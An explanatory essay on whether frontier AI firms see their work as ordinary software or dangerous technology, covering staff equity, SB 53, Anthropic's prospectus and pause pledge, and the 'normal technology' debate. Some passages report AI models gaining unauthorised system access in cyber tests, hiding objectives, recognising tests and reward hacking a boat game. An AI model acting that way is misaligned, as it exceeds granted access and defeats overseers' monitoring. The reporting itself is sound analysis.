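# Ordinary tool or dangerous technology: how AI companies see their work, and what that means for joining or leaving them

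## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier AI company trains, or openly aims to train, the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. People at these companies disagree about what they are making. Some hold the normal-technology view, that AI, however important, will spread and come under law and custom much as electricity or the internet did. Others hold the catastrophic-potential view, that the kind of AI these companies aim to build could escape human control or enable mass harm. A company's self-conception is what the company, or its staff, say and believe they are building and why. It is partly a factual question whether this self-conception changes who joins, what they come to believe and when they leave, and an ethical question whether it should.

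*Behind the Curtain*, a column on the American news site Axios, illustrated the contrast in September 2026 with two characters. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment, uses AI mostly as a search engine and to improve emails and presentations, and does not understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic watches new models all day, sees them beat even the optimistic predictions, and spends nights and weekends with similar people discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. Both characters are types rather than real interviewees, so the column does not show how many people are on either side. One reason it gives for the gap is that the two are looking at different systems, since staff at these companies work with models weeks before the public sees them and see early data on future models months ahead.

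### Three questions in one phrase

"What are we building?" can mean at least three things: what the product does today, what the company is trying to build next, and how bad the worst plausible outcome is.

An AI company can describe its current product as ordinary software and warn that later AI might be catastrophic without contradicting itself. Anthropic sells Claude, an assistant that many customers use to write code. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, lists the industry code for prepackaged software, 7372. That is a fair description of what the company sells. But Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still works there, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported after another researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in protest.

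People often talk past each other about AI. One says "it's a chatbot", the other says "it could kill everyone", and each thinks the other has denied their claim. They usually disagree about whether today's product is a step towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and about how likely the worst case is. Calling the worst case "plausible" leaves its probability unclear, because two people can use that word for the same disaster while their estimates differ a thousandfold.

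### How a model becomes a product, and who does the work

A general AI model begins with pretraining. Engineers feed huge amounts of text and other data to a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. Training software nudges the settings until the network gets good at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. A pretraining team therefore includes people who clean data or keep the chips running as well as people who design the network.

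The result can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, researchers show it examples of good answers and reward it for replies that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also give it problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as programming tasks. Testers then look for dangerous abilities, and managers decide whether to release the model. Most of the leading companies do this under a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Product engineers build the app and the interface that lets other firms' software use the model. Sales staff find customers, policy staff deal with governments, and security staff try to stop anyone stealing the model. Revenue and new investment then pay for the chips that train the next model.

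Because of that loop from sales back to training, a job title is a poor guide to what a job brings about. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make models more powerful. Safety work is meant to make models behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice organisation for people who want to reduce risks of this kind, classes the overwhelming majority of jobs as contributing to acceleration, which means bringing forward the date at which more powerful AI arrives. These jobs include marketing, fundraising, human resources and sales, as well as research on bigger models. The guide makes exceptions for technical safety research, some governance research, the design of release policies, and information security. The organisation reached this judgement after surveying people it regards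 as experts, but nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of a recruiter's or salesperson's work.

Safety work and capabilities work also overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to make models do what people want, and most researchers still class it as a safety technique. But it also made models far more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours ranks training ever larger models as the work that speeds up AI most, with fine-tuning and applications well behind. That ranking dates from August 2024, just before companies began to put large amounts of computing power into reinforcement learning after pretraining, so it now gives people less reason to think a post-training job is harmless.

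### Pay in shares

Much of the pay at these companies comes as shares or promises of shares. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, whatever it is worth by then. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, usually working there for a set time. Vesting is the schedule on which the employee comes to own what the company promised. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the standard start-up schedule as four years with a one-year "cliff", before which nothing vests.

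Suppose a company grants an engineer 4,800 units on that schedule, with monthly instalments after the first year. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. At twelve months she gets 1,200 units, and then 100 more each month. If she resigns after two and a half years, she keeps 3,000 and gives up 1,800.

AI companies have been dropping the vesting cliff. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that OpenAI shortened its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would end it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly made a similar change that summer. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. As a side effect, a new recruit who develops doubts can leave in the fifth month with some vested shares.

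*OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) put OpenAI's staff at about 4,000 and called the $1.5 million average the highest of any technology start-up in history. Anthropic's figures are larger still. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gave a combined $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees when the company's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) based that total on about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted units, valued at the offer price of $83 each. That is an average of $43.9 million per employee, before tax and before the $5.2 billion or so that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. The prospectus does not show how the awards are divided between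 early employees and recent recruits, so the average does not show what any particular employee holds.

The restricted units in this total matter more to the question of who stays and why, because none had met their time-served condition on the day trading began. At $83 each, they come to about $85 billion, which staff could collect only by staying. The shares staff already owned gave them less reason to stay after the listing, since they could sell 10% of them on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

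80,000 Hours uses the phrase "golden handcuffs" for people who stay longer than they think they should. An employee who stays may believe in the work or may be waiting for shares to vest, and outsiders can't tell which. Resigning before shares vest is stronger evidence of what someone believes, because they give up money to do it. That loss is easier to bear for someone who has already sold several million dollars of stock than for someone eight months into the job.

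### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk means a chance of mass death or comparable harm, up to human extinction. People who use the term often don't say how much harm counts as catastrophic. California's legislature had to set a threshold in Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as the first American law on frontier AI safety. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

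A committee analysis for the California State Assembly, written just before the final votes in September 2025, sets out the definition. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises these as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and evading the control of the developer or user. Under the bill, these acts count only if they lead to the mass harm, though the summary lists them beside the casualty figure as if each were enough alone. A risk that a model evades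 its developer's control but causes no harm falls outside the definition.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

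The threshold of 50 is arbitrary, and an earlier version of the bill used 100, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. Both figures are tiny compared with extinction, which would kill more than eight billion people. A single airliner crash can pass the legal threshold for deaths, and most people still consider aviation a normal industry. So someone can agree that AI poses catastrophic risk in California's sense and still hold the normal-technology view. An engineer who says she works on a technology with catastrophic risks could mean harm on California's scale or extinction, so it helps to ask which.

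### From laboratory to listed company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In 2021 seven of its staff left to start Anthropic, a split that 80,000 Hours links to differing views on safety. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use, and within months the laboratories had become product companies with customers and competitors.

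Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. By September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 people. Even if all 300 of its 2023 staff had stayed, more than nine in ten of its present staff joined after it began selling a chatbot. Those who started in 2021 and those who started last spring may not have thought they were joining the same kind of organisation.

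AI companies then began going public. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent a confidential draft of its registration to the American securities regulator. A week later, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, had done the same. SpaceX, which now owns xAI according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, raised $75 billion in its own public share sale that June. Anthropic filed publicly in October and began trading on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it raised $81.3 billion, the largest share offering in history, and that investors valued it at more than $2 trillion for part of that day.

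### What the evidence can show

Charters, filings and job advertisements show what a company wants a given audience to hear, not what its staff believe. Differences in tone between documents written for investors, recruits and legislators can still be informative.

Surveys get closer to that, though the people who answer may not be representative. A single survey also can't show why a view is common at a company, however large the sample. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 employees say that AI could cause a catastrophe. Worried people might have applied because the company talked about danger, or employees might have arrived with no opinion and adopted their colleagues' view. The company might also have once had 200 employees and lost most of the unworried ones. The survey results would be the same in all three cases. 80,000 Hours warns both that staff are "selected for their belief in the company's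 decisions" and that colleagues can change a new employee's mind for reasons she would not endorse. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to question the same people before they joined, while they worked there and after they left.

Experiments can isolate a cause. For example, a researcher can show two groups of job-seekers the same job ad, describe the employer's mission to only one group, and compare how many people in each group apply. But an effect on people choosing a modestly paid job may not hold for someone considering an offer worth millions of dollars, and is even less likely to hold for someone deciding whether to quit.

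Personal accounts give reasons in detail, including ones that survey writers would not have thought to ask about. But they come mostly from people with a reason to speak, often after the decision, when they may remember their reasons as clearer than they were. It is hard to know why others say nothing. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. A former employee who said nothing in those years may have been content or trying to keep her shares.

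Open letters at least give a count of dissenters, and signing one under a real name carries some career risk. But a letter's wording is a compromise, and a colleague who does not sign may disagree with it, fear the consequences, or never have seen it.

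## What AI companies say they are building

AI companies' descriptions of their work differ from company to company, but they also change with the year and the intended reader.

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory with nothing on sale. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff about a reorganisation that would leave the non-profit in control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta posted a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. Anthropic explained why it exists in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) and again, for investors, in its registration statement of October 2026. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in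 his newsletter in October 2025.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French model-maker Mistral, is a useful contrast because he has openly doubted AGI, most bluntly in a 2024 interview with The New York Times. Two coding-tool companies, Anysphere (maker of Cursor) and Cognition (maker of Devin), are also useful contrasts. Both built their products on other companies' models, and in October 2025 they released coding models they had trained themselves.

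| Text | Main readers | Aim | Worst outcome named | What it binds the company to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, charter, 2018 | The public, other laboratories | AGI that benefits everyone | A race with no time for safety; harmful uses; concentrated power | Helping a careful rival that gets close to AGI first |
| Anthropic, Core Views, 2023 | Researchers, recruits, officials | Learning how to make powerful AI safe | AI that nobody can control | Sounding the alarm if safety proves impossible |
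| Mensch, interview, 2024 | Newspaper readers, customers | Useful models that businesses can adapt | American firms shaping other cultures | Nothing |
| Altman, letter, 2025 | Staff | A very capable tool for everyone | Some misuse, far outweighed by the good | Keeping the non-profit in control |
| Zuckerberg, letter, 2025 | The public, recruits, investors | Superintelligence for personal goals | AI that replaces much of society | Nothing specific |
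| Clark, essay, 2025 | Newsletter readers | Public honesty about what AI is | Systems with goals of their own that design their successors | Nothing |
| Anthropic, registration, 2026 | Investors, regulators | Advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Existential risk to humanity | Weighing the public benefit against profit |
| Anysphere, recruiting pages, 2025 | Recruits | Automating coding | None | Nothing |

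Few of these texts bind anyone. Anthropic has the strongest legal duty. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is endangering humanity can't.

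### Tool or creature

Altman told staff that OpenAI "is not a normal company" and never would be, referring to its mission and ownership. He described what it was building in more familiar terms, saying that AGI would be the most capable tool in history and that everyone would get to use it. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought such a system too dangerous for anyone but a trusted few. He now expected that some people would misuse it, but that the good would outweigh the harm by orders of magnitude.

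Calling AI a "tool" implies that a user decides what to do with it, and so that the main danger is the wrong person using it. People who fear that AI will escape human control are worried about a system whose actions no user decides. Altman's letter could be entirely right about misuse and still not address that fear.

Clark rejected the word. He compared the public to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light to find a pile of clothes. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find real creatures, and those who insist on seeing a pile of clothes are in danger. In one of his examples, an AI playing a racing game learned to drive its boat in circles, catching fire as it went, because hitting the same targets repeatedly earned more points than finishing the race. He argued that newer systems show signs of recognizing when people are testing them and have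 begun to help build their successors.

Clark's tone was much calmer when he worked for OpenAI. In written testimony to Congress, Clark (2018) defined AI safety as the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems "predictable and interpretable". By 2025 he was telling readers that the systems were not predictable or interpretable. The technology had changed a great deal in those seven years, but so had his audience. He was speaking for his employer when he testified, and was freer to say he was afraid when he wrote in a newsletter.

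Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that superintelligence was "in sight" and that Meta had seen glimpses of its systems improving themselves. The harm he described at most length was that other companies might use AI to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts. He gave safety a sentence or two, promising rigour and care about which models Meta would release openly. A recruit can learn from the letter how ambitious Meta is, but very little about whether its leaders think the work could kill anyone.

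Mensch told The New York Times that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. His company, Mistral, has acted accordingly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Mistral, the top European AI company, "scored dead last on safety". Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek received the only three failing grades. But the institute campaigns on the extreme risks of AI, and a company that thinks those risks are imaginary would expect to do badly on such an index.

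Anysphere told recruits that it wanted to build the engineer of the future, a programmer working with AI who would be many times more productive than one working alone. Cognition called itself an applied AI lab. Neither pitch mentioned whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and most software companies wouldn't mention it either. The two pitches are perhaps the clearest case of the normal-technology view as a working assumption, which a new employee can absorb without hearing anyone argue for it.

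### What Anthropic told its investors

AI companies made their largest claims about AI's importance when addressing investors. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that AI would transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet had. That claim goes well beyond the comparisons that the normal-technology view rests on.

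The sentence about extinction is far more guarded. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and outside it that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It gave no probability, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the document closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic tries to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

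That criticism is fair for extinction but less fair for nearer dangers, which Anthropic described bluntly. It stated as fact that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and conceded that people had already bypassed its safeguards. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), it also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the task.

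Other passages concern Anthropic's ability to detect problems with its models. These models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could damage the work meant to detect misbehaviour. The company warned that models were getting better at hiding their objectives, which might make its measurements of their behaviour worse. It added that a single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

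Yet the process behind many of these warnings, recursive self-improvement, is also the business plan. It means using AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to achieve this, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. That plan can give investors a reason to buy even if employees who believe the risk section see it as a reason to leave.

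Anthropic tries to address this conflict through its governance. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a good-governance body than one built to oversee AI safety.

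### Promises that changed

OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI had plenty of room to avoid keeping this promise, since it would judge which rivals were safety-conscious and settle the details case by case.

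In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles without that clause. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* counted twelve mentions of AGI in the charter, which matches the charter's text, and two in the new document. It concluded that OpenAI now presented itself as a company deploying AI at scale, and making business decisions accordingly, rather than as a laboratory racing towards one capability. OpenAI said the wider focus extended its policy of releasing AI in steps, because "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", as quoted in index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. That is a reason to discuss today's AI as well as AGI, but it does not explain why OpenAI dropped the promise to help a rival.

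OpenAI has gradually changed the mission it states in its tax returns. The 2016 version, reprinted by Fortune (2026), was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to share its plans openly. Willison, a software developer, compared the successive versions and found cuts beginning in 2018. By the 2024 return, the mission was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It no longer mentioned financial return or included the word "safely", which OpenAI had added a few years earlier.

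The absence of "safely", which critics emphasized, shows little because the new sentence is almost word for word the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Dropping the financial clause matters more, because OpenAI was turning its business into a company that could give investors ordinary shares.

OpenAI was talking less about AGI but doing more of the testing that people worried about AGI had asked for. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for independent audits before new systems were released and for public standards on when to stop a training run. Three years later, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its use of outside testers.

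Anthropic's best-known promise, made in 2023 in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

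Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. The argument is that careless developers will set the pace if careful ones stop. That may be true, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made its promise about pausing, and a pause was always going to harm the company most when rivals were close. Anyone who joined Anthropic because of that promise saw the company drop it once it looked likely to require a pause.

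Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). She had also criticized the original policy for focusing on future catastrophes at the expense of harm that chatbots already do.

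The remaining duty is mostly to test and report. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists checks for deception and misuse, consultation with outside experts, and evaluations by British and American government institutes and by METR, an independent testing group. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic will host outside evaluators whatever others do, but will slow down only if its competitors do too.

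### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to help their business. Warning that a machine could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which can attract investors and engineers. A company that worries in public may also look more trustworthy to customers. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, saw a political motive. After Clark's essay, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as Briefs Finance (2025) reported. He meant that it was frightening officials into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

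If the suspicion is right, we would expect the companies to warn most loudly in front of people with money, to warn more often around fundraising, and to drop the warnings when they start costing them money. We would also expect their leaders to be calmer in private.

The timing evidence is suggestive but weak. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that a model called Mythos was too dangerous for public release, and that on 4 June, three days after announcing its draft share registration, the company published a report about AI building AI. But Anthropic publishes warnings often and has raised money nearly as often, so some would fall close together by chance. The blog doesn't count the warnings that came when they had no commercial benefit.

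In late 2024 Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the AI industry, looked at who was warning that AI could cause human extinction. The firms with the most AI to sell mostly dismissed the idea, though they would have had the most reason to spread it if fear of extinction helped to sell AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the current heads of the largest technology firms, Lovely found only Elon Musk stating outright that AI could end humanity.

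Lovely also looked at what people had said before they had a product. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He said such things less often as OpenAI grew. By November 2023 he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only specific downside he named was job disruption. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that the founders' worry, discussed in private, was usually "quite a genuine concern".

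This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic in particular gained from alarm. Microsoft sells to cautious corporate buyers and doesn't need a frightening reputation, while a new laboratory has to give talented people a reason to join. The writer Jasmine Sun has said that messages emphasizing risk helped with recruitment. Altman was already looking for backers in 2015, and Musk, who was alarmed about AI by then, became one. Altman's later change of tone could mean that he was a cynic who no longer needed the fear, or that he was sincere but had lawyers and investors to answer to.

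Anthropic's conduct under pressure is more informative. A week after Sacks's attack, Amodei (2025) stressed in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" and agreed with Vice President JD Vance about maximising useful applications. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes the statement as clearly meant to calm investors. If so, the warnings had made investors nervous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were meant to attract investors.

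Anthropic's registration statement is weaker evidence for either side than it first appears. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that American law requires any company selling shares to the public to disclose what could go wrong. Before the filing, the newsletter The State of AI argued that these rules assume the worst outcome is financial, and that Anthropic would be legally exposed if it played down extinction while its own alignment chief was publicly warning of it. The company's lawyers therefore had reason to include the risk of extinction regardless of its marketing value.

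The length of the risk section isn't much help either. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks out of 335 for Anthropic, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills gives 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta when it went public. But the section ran to 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing firm that isn't expected to endanger humanity.

Anthropic's share prospectus puts less emphasis on the risk of human extinction than the company's own staff do in public. If talk of extinction helped sell shares, the prospectus is where Anthropic should have emphasized it most. Anthropic instead presented itself to investors as careful. The founders' letter to them describes a "deeply values-driven organization" created to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. That supports the milder suspicion that Anthropic profits from a reputation for safety, though it could do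 so and still mean everything it says.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could "escape human control" while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interest.

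The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. About 430 people had signed by the following evening (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Some signatories had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

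Constantin (2026) observed in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence could well destroy humanity. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both could sign because the text cites Anthropic's own warnings about the danger and never asserts the danger directly. Signatories need only believe that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match what it says, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many people think AI could be catastrophic.

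The Center for AI Safety first accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as an advantage. This is the best documented of the accusations. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) traces the pitch to a leaked 2023 investor presentation that promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". It also cites Anthropic's registration statement, which disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code and that the company might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

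Nobody disputes the second charge, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause. The third, that it lobbied to weaken safety bills, is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute objects that Anthropic would not back an earlier California bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and that a federal bill Anthropic drafted, leaked in October 2026, would weaken state laws. But Anthropic supported California's Senate Bill 53, which was one of Sacks's grievances against it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the leaked draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out things Anthropic eventually wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that by circulating a bill, a company shows what it is prepared to accept.

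The statement's preamble says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles out Anthropic for the way it portrays itself. "Not a safe AI company" therefore does not mean "less safe than the others". The statement would be of little help to an engineer choosing between Anthropic and xAI, but more useful to one who assumed that joining Anthropic meant joining a safety project.

After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson said in September that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it had removed the best-known promise seven months earlier. By the end of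 November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) addressed the defence that the race will happen anyway and that a careful company should be in it. He said he had no confident answer on whether that makes it right to build something that threatens everyone's life. But he argued that anyone who takes on the job also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to do it, and that this duty includes speaking plainly. When the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked about what Coxon had or hadn't meant, and then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

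## The dispute over whether AI is a normal technology

Amodei's answer to Cooper was a judgement about the future, and most of the disagreement about what AI companies are building is also about the future. People who agree about what today's models can do still disagree about how fast better models will change the world and whether anyone will be able to control them.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, named the calmer view in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They meant the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replied point by point later that year. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies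 automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence.

### What "normal" leaves room for

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, even though both transformed the economy. Normal technologies can also be harmful. The Industrial Revolution brought exploitation and harsh working conditions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may bring mass surveillance, heavy job losses in particular occupations and a greater concentration of power. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species whose own development determines what happens to people.

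"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis. It also forecasts a median outcome without giving probabilities, which leaves room for a much worse one. Someone who shares Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster would also expect no disaster in the median outcome.

The label "normal technology" has caused confusion, as a legal scholar expected in a review on Jotwell. The scholar pointed out that the argument does not oppose laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the label because Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, which few people would call normal.

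### Why the effects might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into an application that someone can use. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use it, and diffusion is the spread of those decisions through society. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden improvement in what models can do in the laboratory need not cause sudden change elsewhere.

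Electric power did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants. The gains came once they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which meant new buildings, new ways of organising work and different hiring and training.

Where mistakes can cause serious harm, caution slows adoption further. Epic, a medical-software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

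Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the usual measures of progress. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, which rewards memorised knowledge. The legal work that would change the profession most if AI could do it, such as preparing court filings, is also the hardest to score because it has no single right answer.

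"AI as Normal Technology" argues that however capable a system is, it can do great harm only if it gains the power to act, so people should limit what it can access. Engineers already have ways of doing this. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system that crosses a preset limit, and monitoring alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. None of these methods requires a human to approve every action, which would destroy most of the benefit of automation.

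Narayanan and Kapoor expect the flaws in a badly designed system to show early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone considered putting it in charge of a factory. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions on a disastrous scale, by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later settled the matter, which no measurement could do for nuclear war.

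"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks, over nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few organisations. It argues that nonproliferation is unlikely to work, because the knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Resilience measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer security, and requiring companies to report accidents.

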